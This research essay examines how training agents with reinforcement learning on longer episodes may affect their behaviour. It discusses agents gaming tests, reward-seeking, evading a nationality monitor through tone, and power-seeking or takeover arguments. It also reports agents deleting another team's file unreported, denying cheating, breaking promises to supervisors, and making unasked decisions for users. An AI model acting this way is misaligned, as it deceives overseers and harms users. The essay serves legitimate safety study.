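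Some of his doubts hold up better. He suggested that carefully chosen first trajectories would help, but wasn't sure they would give RL a good enough start. In KLong, most of the gain came from imitating another model's long runs. The 2026 successes are also mostly in software, where environments are easy to copy. They are much weaker evidence about laboratory experiments that take a week and can't be run 16 times in parallel.

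In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL training needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Early RL runs were so small that developers could afford such increases, but he expects increases of this size to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

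Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that using more compute at inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it points out that data on RL scaling are thin, that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that RL can enable models to solve tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved.

Ord's point about information can't fully explain his estimate of how much compute RL needs. If each token provided a small but constant amount of information, RL would need a lot of compute, but each further gain wouldn't need more than the last. Growing episode length could cause that increase. Going from 10,000 to 700,000 tokens per grade means generating 70 times as much text for each grade, and reading that text back takes additional compute.

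Alibaba's run suggests that a grade can also become more useful. Its 48 updates used about 25,000 graded rollouts, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training, and still raised the benchmark score by six points. The model was far stronger at the start, and partial credit made each score more informative than a pass or a fail. The small amount of feedback per token therefore did not prevent learning from episodes of this length. The experiment compared ways of scheduling GPUs, so it doesn't test whether using the same compute for longer answers would have raised the score more.

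## Which consequences longer episodes reward

In a longer episode, the grade can reflect more of the later effects of an agent's actions, including effects the developer didn't want. An agent may score well because it prepared carefully in the first hour, or because something it did then made the final tests easier to pass. The training update reinforces both in the same way.

### A tool that pays off in the third hour

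Suppose an agent has three hours to build a program. Early on, it can spend ten minutes writing a script that compares the program's output with the specification. The script is of little use until the last half-hour, when the agent joins the parts together and has to find out why they don't fit. The agent writes the script in half of all rollouts, and 45 per cent of those pass the final tests, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

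The average success rate is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.375. If passing earns a reward of 1, the mean advantages are

with the tool: 0.45 − 0.375 = +0.075

without the tool: 0.30 − 0.375 = −0.075

Single rollouts vary much more than this, but over many of them the tool becomes more common.

Suppose the trainer instead ends the episode after one hour and grades only the first component, which works in 60 per cent of rollouts whether or not the agent built the tool. Both mean advantages are then 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so training does not reinforce building the tool. If the ten minutes spent on it lowered the one-hour success rate to 50 per cent, the mean advantages would be −0.05 with the tool and +0.05 without, and training would discourage building it even though it helps over three hours.

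The same arithmetic applies to an early act that corrupts the final tests. Suppose half the rollouts change a settings file in the first hour, and the change later makes the final tests skip some of the hardest cases. The program works in 30 per cent of rollouts with or without the change, but the change raises the recorded success rate from 30 to 45 per cent. The mean advantages are again +0.075 and −0.075. A grade after one hour, before those tests run, would give the change no credit.

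If the change accidentally damages the test data and the recorded success rate falls from 30 to 15 per cent, the signs reverse. The rollouts that made the change average −0.075, and training teaches the model not to change the file. The one-hour grade would not reflect this damage either. Lengthening the episode can therefore discourage careless damage and encourage cheating in the same run. Some laboratories run hidden tests on a separate copy of the work, which can remove the reward for cheating without shortening the episode.

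### From useful habits to instrumental subgoals

A checking tool helps only with work that a script can check, but some other early steps help with almost any long task. An agent can gather information before it acts, keep some of its budget in reserve, and avoid being interrupted before it finishes. These steps have much more time to help on a three-hour task than on a one-minute task. If they raise the score on thousands of different tasks, training could turn them into general habits. Philosophers call such aims instrumental subgoals, because they are useful for reaching other goals. A model could learn to acquire resources and resist being stopped in situations where nobody wants it to.

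The idea predates language-model agents. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized it, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper measures a state's power by drawing a random reward for every state, calculating the best average reward the agent can get from there on, and averaging that over many draws.

In their simplest example, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has no choices, so its power is 0.5, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A third agent can stay where it is or alternate between two states, but can't settle in the second one. Its power is

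(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which is about 0.67 when γ is close to 0 and falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1. To an agent that considers only the next step, the third position is as good as the second. Only an agent that gives weight to later steps loses anything by being unable to settle.

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This preference disappears when the discount factor γ is 0 and rewards are random, because every neighbouring state is equally likely to offer the highest immediate reward. Ending an episode early has a similar effect because it also removes later rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that greedier policies may still accumulate short-term power, so a short horizon probably changes which resources are worth having without making all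 of them worthless.

These theorems describe optimal policies, averaged over many possible rewards. Training produces an imperfect policy for one particular reward, and Turner and colleagues left that case to future work. The inference from avoiding shutdown to harming people has even less support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

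Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), applied the argument to a training process much like today's. A fictional company uses RL on a wide range of tasks to train a model called Alex to maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of each episode. The company picks tasks that promote long-range planning because it wants a model that can do research. Alex also learns how people grade it. While they can check its work, the most it can do to gain extra reward is deceive them occasionally. Once it is doing research faster than anyone can follow, taking control of its own rewards would earn it more. Cotra argues that Alex would also have reason to take control under most other motives, since control would bring security and resources, and that penalising failed attempts could teach it to be more patient.

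Cotra assumes a company that races ahead and takes only the most obvious precautions. The argument also relies on varied tasks and on Alex understanding its training, and longer episodes alone don't guarantee either.

### Whether training would reinforce these subgoals

RL can reinforce a behaviour only if the model tries it. In Alibaba's run of about 25,000 graded rollouts, an act that a model attempts once in 100,000 rollouts would have had about a 22 per cent chance of occurring at least once. Models easily try gathering information, because a pretrained model already searches and reads files. Attempts to avoid being shut down are probably much rarer at the start of training, though pretraining text contains many descriptions of them.

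The environment also has to reward the behaviour. Extra searching often increases the reward, and several of the search agents trained in 2025 searched more after RL. Saving tokens increases it where the software sets a token budget. Avoiding interruption brings little reward in the systems that laboratories have described. DeepSeek and Moonshot both resume paused rollouts where they stopped, so the interruption doesn't affect the agent's score and the agent can't learn to avoid it. Zhipu drops rollouts in which the sandbox crashed, so an agent can't learn from those either. A deadline does affect the score, but unless the sandbox gives the agent some way to change the clock, it can respond only by working faster.

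Finally, random variation between rollouts can hide a habit's benefit. In a group of 16 rollouts of the three-hour task, eight with the checking tool and eight without, those without it would do better about 19 per cent of the time, and the update would then favour working without the tool. With 512 rollouts, the number in one of Alibaba's updates, that would happen less than once in a thousand updates. But the tool's effect is large, at 15 percentage points. For a habit that adds only one point, an update of 512 rollouts would favour the habit only about 60 per cent of the time, and detecting the effect reliably would take around 34,000 rollouts, more than Alibaba's entire run.

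Rare attempts are even harder to learn from. If the model builds the checking tool in only 1 per cent of rollouts, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts contain no example of it.

Information gathering probably meets all three conditions in current training, and keeping resources meets them in some environments. The published evidence gives little reason to think that training directly rewards avoiding interruption, although a model trained to finish long jobs might still generalise to avoiding it. But developers also add reward terms that discourage extra preparation, such as Cursor's penalty for effort and MiniMax's reward for speed.

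### Two meanings of "episode"

The three-hour example assumes that the episode ends when the developer says it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this assumption in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training to gain power later. He uses *intuitive episode* for the natural-seeming unit that designers have in mind, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

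The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on what an action causes in August, so the maximum is six months. The incentivized episode can also be much shorter. If each hour of a three-hour job gets its own grade, and later grades don't affect the updates to earlier hours, it lasts one hour. It can also be longer than the intuitive episode. In Carlsmith's example of text prediction, a designer might call each token an episode, but the network's computations at one token also feed into its predictions of later ones, so training also rewards computations that improve those later predictions.

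A reader of Carlsmith's report objected that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused, and that its definition rules out something that might merely be rare. Carlsmith had already conceded part of this: a goal that extends past the incentivized episode can sometimes earn more reward within it, perhaps because the goal is simpler to represent, and then it is natural to say that training favours the longer-term goal. The definition is still useful because it identifies which real events can change the training update.

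*Scheming AIs* considers a case in which no takeover could succeed for at least six months. A model that cares only about its reward in the current episode would have no incentive to work towards a takeover if its episodes were shorter than that. If it had evidence that other AI systems were planning one, and could earn reward by reporting them, it would have an incentive to do so. Longer episodes weaken this protection, though a three-hour episode is still far shorter than six months.

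### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training meant to ignore future reward actually ignores it. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point.

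| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With γ = 0, the algorithm should ignore the next step's reward and learn to defect. A simple policy gradient learned to defect almost every time.

Carlsmith explains why with a similar example, in which defecting earns more than cooperating whether an episode starts in a good position or a bad one. The update favours defecting in both cases and gives no credit to whatever led to the good start. GRPO has this property by construction if every rollout in a group starts from the same state, because a better start raises the whole group's average and cancels out. Carlsmith was less sure about methods that compare a reward with a general expectation, since they might reinforce every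 action taken in a good episode.

Krueger and colleagues found two ways the longer-term incentive could return. One was population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the software regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has been cooperating scores better, so it is more likely to be copied. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate even though each agent's learning rule still had γ = 0.

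The other was Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. An agent that cooperates on one step has usually cooperated on the step before, so its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from good starting positions. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

Rotating the agents through different copies of the environment mostly solved the problem in this game, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. The same fix failed in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made that recommender more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests faster and drove the audience towards a single type of user, who was easier to predict.

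Krueger and colleagues used tiny networks in artificial environments, so the failure rates are weak evidence about language models, but the same mechanism could apply to them. A laboratory that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best results over the following month is also selecting on outcomes outside any episode. Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than gradient descent. That seems right, because a laboratory chooses among a handful of versions, while a single gradient update uses hundreds of rollouts.

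### Goals that outlast the reward

Training doesn't reward outcomes after the incentivized episode, but a model can still learn goals that include them. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn "get coins in the next ten minutes" or "get as many coins as possible, ever". Both goals can produce the same behaviour during those ten minutes and so lead to the same reward.

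One reason to expect a goal that extends past the episode is that goals don't usually have an end date. A model trained to solve mathematics problems may have the goal of solving the problem, however long that takes, and Carlsmith suggests that making it indifferent to what happens after five minutes would take extra work. A model may also measure time in tokens or tool calls. A limit of 100 clicks doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours, so a goal that stays within the episode during training may extend past it in use. A model that starts with a mix of habits might also reflect on them later and settle on a goal without a time limit. Carlsmith doubts that humans are good evidence for this, since many people don't reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

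The main reason to doubt that training produces goals extending beyond the episode is that such a goal lowers the model's reward whenever it changes what the model does in training. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. It fails the task, and training makes it less likely to write such letters. Developers can also set up these choices deliberately. For example, they can offer a model trained to collect coins fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode ends, and penalise it for accepting. This works less well once the model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins for ever could then refuse the offer, and so do well in training, so that training doesn't change its goal.

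Training might also directly make a model's goal longer-term, if a model with long-term goals would cooperate with training and score better than one with a slightly wrong short-term goal. But gradient descent changes a model in small steps. Carlsmith doubts, without ruling it out, that a slightly longer-term goal would improve the score when the model still couldn't avoid later changes to its goals.

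None of these arguments depends much on episode length, and Carlsmith says the case against goals that extend past the episode applies equally to episodes of five minutes and one month. In either case, training cannot penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But Carlsmith thinks month-long episodes would make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it would already have more of the skills needed to pursue a long-term goal. Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition, offered without justification, that a model which already cares about a whole month is more likely to come to care about consequences with no time limit.

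The argument about skills is the stronger of the two, and it applies to the three-hour task, where building a checking tool for later use is a small piece of long-range planning. But a model can plan well without a goal that outlasts the job, and it can get the same skills from pretraining on text about long projects. The sources here contain arguments and analogies, but no experiment that varies episode length and measures how far a model's goals extend.

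### Rewards from later replies and live users

Chat training in 2022 graded each reply before the user had acted on it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy proposed by Liang and colleagues, in which raters see the simulated outcome of a model's answer before they judge it. The aim was to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In the earlier example of the stained shirt, the rater would read a simulated message saying that the bleach had ruined the shirt, and would mark the advice down.

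The model still writes only one reply, so its token and turn counts don't change, but the grade now depends on a later consequence, which the simulator generates. If the simulator doesn't predict that bleach damages wool, the simulated user will be pleased with a reply that recommends bleaching it.

*How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes how Cursor trains its model on feedback from real users. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their responses into rewards, using signals such as whether the user went on to ask for changes. It then trains the model on those rewards and releases the new version if it shows no regressions on Cursor's own benchmark. The whole process takes about five hours.

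This lets the reward reflect effects that no prepared test would measure, such as a user immediately asking for a rewrite of a patch that passed every test. The short loop also limits how late an effect can occur and still count. If each pass uses only the latest responses, a bug that a user finds three weeks later comes too late to count against the patch that caused it. Waiting longer for users' responses would make the data less like what the current model would do.

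Live feedback also creates new ways for a model to earn reward without writing better code. The model could sound so confident that users don't check its code, which could reduce requests for changes just as better code would. It could also drive away the users who are hardest to please, as in Krueger and colleagues' recommender. The account of Cursor's training doesn't report whether either has happened.

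### Training without resets between tasks

Most agent training starts every task with an empty history and a clean computer, so a checking tool the agent leaves on disk is deleted before the next task could use it. In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta trained an agent on several tasks in a row without clearing anything between them.

The tasks came from a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Each training example began with a long session of about 100,000 tokens that an earlier copy of the model had produced, including its mistakes. Only about a quarter of the tasks in these sessions had succeeded. From that point, the trainer ran eight separate continuations, each covering the same six new tasks. The reward for task i was

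Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of r for the later tasks)

where rᵢ is the score on the task itself. The last task counted only its own score. The earlier session was fixed, and the model got no credit or blame for it.

In Carlsmith's terms, the intuitive episode is one task and the incentivized episode runs to the end of the sixth. The formula gives the later tasks little weight. Suppose the agent builds a checking tool in the first task, and the tool raises the success rate on each of the other five by 15 percentage points. That adds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 to the first task's reward. Training would favour building the tool only if doing so lowered the success rate on the first task by less than about 2.6 points, even though the tool would produce an average of 0.75 extra successes over the five later tasks.

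Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same 9,600 tasks. They tested it on new smartphone tasks and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks unlike any in the training. In sequential tests, the model solved many tasks in one continuous session.

| Training | Smartphone search, sequential | Coding, isolated | Coding, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 87.9% | 45.8% | 25.6% |
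| Single tasks, fresh start | 87.9% | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long session | 92.1% | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, fresh start | 90.1% | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long session | 92.5% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the gain came from training with a long history already in place. One variant trained on single tasks that followed a long session, so it gave no credit for later tasks. It scored within 0.7 points of the full method on coding, well inside the margin of error, but the full method used 21 to 41 per cent fewer output tokens. When Froger and colleagues trained on six-task sequences without credit for later tasks, results were only slightly worse.

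This is good evidence that models need practice at working in a cluttered session, but weak evidence that rewarding one task for its effect on the next matters much. The tasks were independent, though, and later results had a weight of only 15 per cent. Such rewards might matter more if each task built on the previous one, as in a real software project.

The paper also shows that scripts and loopholes can carry over between tasks. In one test session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks. Across three leading models, runs with scripts that had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for runs with scripts that checked for missing records. This doesn't prove that the limits caused the failures, since the two kinds of script may have come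 up in different tasks. In a pilot coding test with a faulty container, agents found hidden solutions in early tasks and kept using them, which never happened when each task began afresh. Froger and colleagues excluded that run. In training, credit for later tasks would have reinforced the search for such a loophole just as it would reinforce building a legitimate tool.

### MONA: rewarding foresight

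*MONA* tries to keep the useful tool and lose the corrupted tests. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL reinforces an action for its own reward plus everything that follows. MONA, which a team at Google DeepMind developed, reinforces it only for

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens. When the agent builds its checking tool, an overseer who sees the point of it can reward it at once. When the agent changes the settings file, an overseer who sees no use in the change gives it nothing, and the higher test score two hours later doesn't flow back to it. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the change was harmful.

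Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" reports tests of the method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test-writing reward checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models had tried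 this cheat during training.

In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised this. The model trained with MONA made decisions that were about as good as possible without using nationality.

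The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in, so an agent that blocked the camera's view could score twice. This setting comes closest to a direct test of length, because Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to cheat by blocking the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

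They also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job after each rewrite, and its result served as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the copy responded to the tone of the rewritten application just as the original had. This is why they object to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues proposed. Simulated outcomes may reduce sycophancy in a single reply, but they also restore the reward for setting up a trick that succeeds later.

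MONA stops agents from learning unexpected strategies, including good ones. If the overseer thinks building the checking tool is a waste of ten minutes, the agent won't learn to build it, however often it would have helped. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. MONA also can't prevent single-step cheats, such as writing code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the models of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

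Both language-model experiments had two steps per episode, so they don't show whether MONA works over hundreds of steps. The Alibaba rollout that built a Python toolkit contained 636 model calls. Approving each call separately would require about 326,000 judgements for an update of 512 such rollouts. An AI overseer could make that many, but its errors would become part of the reward. Judging larger blocks of work would require fewer approvals. But MONA removes the incentive only for cheats that span more than one block, so an agent could learn to change the settings file and benefit from the change within a single block.

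## How models trained on long episodes behave

Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among Kimi K3's limitations and attributes it to training that emphasized long, hard tasks. When K3 meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents.

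Moonshot's explanation is somewhat credible because the company knows how it trained K3. But Moonshot does not report how often K3 makes unexpected decisions, or compare K3 with a version trained on shorter tasks.

Training could have had this effect because many automated environments have no user to answer questions. In Rufus-Air's setup, for example, a rollout ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so an agent that stops to ask which of two databases to use ends the episode with the job unfinished. An agent that guesses has some chance of passing, and RL would therefore reinforce guessing. The same would happen on a ten-minute task without a user, so the cause would be the lack of a user rather than the episode's length.

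Episode length also affects how often people notice the problem. If one turn in fifty is ambiguous, a 25-turn job has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one ambiguous turn, and a 300-turn job almost certainly contains one. People who gave K3 longer jobs would therefore see more unexpected decisions, even if K3 were no more likely than its predecessor to make one on any given turn.

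Proactiveness may even have spread without raising the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden quality that sets its chance of a reward, and some also have a trait that tends to occur alongside high quality but has no effect on the reward. The trait still became more common during RL. If the rollouts where K3 solves its hardest tasks also tend to be the ones where it continues without asking, training could reinforce both behaviors.

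OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models stop. Unlike Moonshot, OpenAI compares its model with earlier ones, but those probably differed in many ways besides training for long tasks. In a discussion of misalignment in OpenAI's unreleased models, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company was relying more heavily on RL for longer agent tasks. His guess is weak evidence linking episode length to misalignment, since OpenAI hasn't published the episode lengths that could confirm it.

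### Longer demonstrations for terminal agents

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) measured how an agent's behaviour changes with the length of its training material. They used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, to train four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 59,000 terminal sessions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They cut the sessions off at a different length for each copy (roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens), then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench.

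| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes that included recovery from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time | 10 hours | 22 hours | 35 hours | 51 hours |

Longer sessions helped the model recover from errors. On a task to modernise an old Fortran build, which always fails at first, the 4K model succeeded in two of eight attempts and the 16K model in seven. An early cutoff removes the later parts of a session, where the teacher works out why its first attempt failed. The only endings that remain are those of short sessions, which may be why the 4K model tended to give up early.

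Dang and colleagues also found what they call over-persistence. On a web-scraping task, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then repeated the same correction or broke the script. It succeeded five times, while the 8K model had succeeded in all eight attempts. On a task with the text editor Vim, successes fell from five at 8K to three at 16K, and the average run grew from 13.0 steps to 23.1. (The paper calls these steps "episodes".)

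The evidence for over-persistence is thin. At the task level, it comes from only the scraper and Vim tasks, and Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes in eight as noise. The 12K model, which they consider the best balanced, did worse than the 16K model on both tasks, with three successes on the scraper and one in Vim. The 4K model had the longest Vim runs, at 28.3 steps. Across all tasks, the average successful run lengthened from 10.8 steps at 12K to 12.7 at 16K, but part of that increase may come from the 16K model solving more tasks that need a long run.

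The choice of sessions seems to matter as well as their length. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the 8K model further on half of the eligible long sessions, choosing those whose later parts it predicted best. The cutoff was still 16K, but successful attempts rose from 110 to 122. On one task that both 16K versions solved every time, the average run fell from 17.5 steps to 9.9.

This is fairly good evidence that longer demonstrations help an agent recover from errors, although the longest cutoff also meant five times as much training as the shortest. It is weak evidence about RL because the model copied another model's sessions and never received a reward, so it couldn't learn whether its own early shortcuts led to better results later.

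### Cheating on agent tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by reading the hidden tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly prevents the wider misbehavior.

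That links cheating to other misbehaviour. Longer episodes would contribute to the other misbehaviour only if they led to more cheating, and published cheating rates can't show whether they do.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives several of the rates.

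| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA. These results don't show whether training on long episodes contributed. Zhipu and Moonshot have both described RL on long agent tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated least, also sell agents for long jobs. They haven't published their episode lengths, which could be longer or shorter than Moonshot's. The models also differ in size, in safety training and probably in how easy their training tasks were to cheat on. Cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eight even between two Google DeepMind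 models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Changing the prompt can also change cheating rates a great deal, without further training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 models on 23 security challenges under three prompts. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although it made four models cheat more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating is common among agents, but these comparisons don't isolate a cause in training.

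### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, come closer to isolating a cause because they compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single RL run, which trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. They wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

A model that aims to please users and one that aims to please the grader will usually write the same code. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

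R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sided with the grader. The documents describe both preferences because, in early experiments, models that read about only one party tended to assume that other parties had the same preference. For the main coding results, Højmark and colleagues convert the shares to log-odds so that features already very common or very rare remain comparable. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

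Across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

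| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, but it doesn't show that longer episodes caused the growth. The late checkpoint had also received more RL. If o3's responses lengthened during training, as R1-Zero's did, the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of more training. The late checkpoint may also have been better at working out how its graders operated.

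Episode length could still matter, because a longer episode gives an agent in a sandbox more time to look for the script that will grade it. In some evaluations, o3 checkpoints looked for this script in up to a third of samples. But opening a file called `grader.py` takes only one command, so a short episode may be enough.

RL may not produce reward-seeking in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the o3 study on Ai2's Olmo 3, using versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 is less capable than o3 and probably had much less RL.

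### Variety of training environments

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a theory of why traits spread during RL. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The diversity of training environments may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

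A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose each update that rewards a strategy multiplies the odds of the model using it by 1.1. Working out what the grader rewards, or grader-seeking, helps in every environment, so every update strengthens it. A specialised trick helps in only one environment, but it starts out 1,000 times as common there as grader-seeking.

| Training | Growth in grader-seeking | Growth in the specialised trick | Final odds of grader-seeking to trick |
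|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates, one environment | 13,781-fold | 13,781-fold | 1 to 1,000 |
| 100 updates, ten environments | 13,781-fold | 2.6-fold | 5 to 1 |
| 50 updates, ten environments | 117-fold | 1.6-fold | 1 to 14 |

In the first row, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays far ahead. In the second row, each specialised trick gets only a tenth of the updates, and grader-seeking overtakes it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominate, even when it starts out very rare.

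In the last row, episodes are twice as long but compute is unchanged, so training has about half as many updates and grader-seeking does not catch up. Longer episodes slow reward-seeking in this example, so this kind of argument doesn't imply that they encourage it. The example assumes that knowing the grader's criteria helps no more on a long, open-ended job than on a short one. If it does help more, each update would strengthen grader-seeking by more, and longer episodes could speed it up instead.

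Training variety and episode length have often increased together. Kimi K3's training, for example, emphasised long tasks and used a very wide range of sandboxes. If K3 were found to seek reward more than earlier Kimi models, the toy model would give a reason to suspect that the variety of its training was the cause, but comparing the models would not be enough to rule out episode length.

### An experiment that varies only length

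None of the studies described here varies only the episode length, with the same model, tasks and training compute, and then tests how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues varied length while keeping the required reasoning the same, but measured whether the model learned the task rather than how it behaved. Farquhar and colleagues found more cheating when an agent optimised further ahead, but only in a small grid environment.

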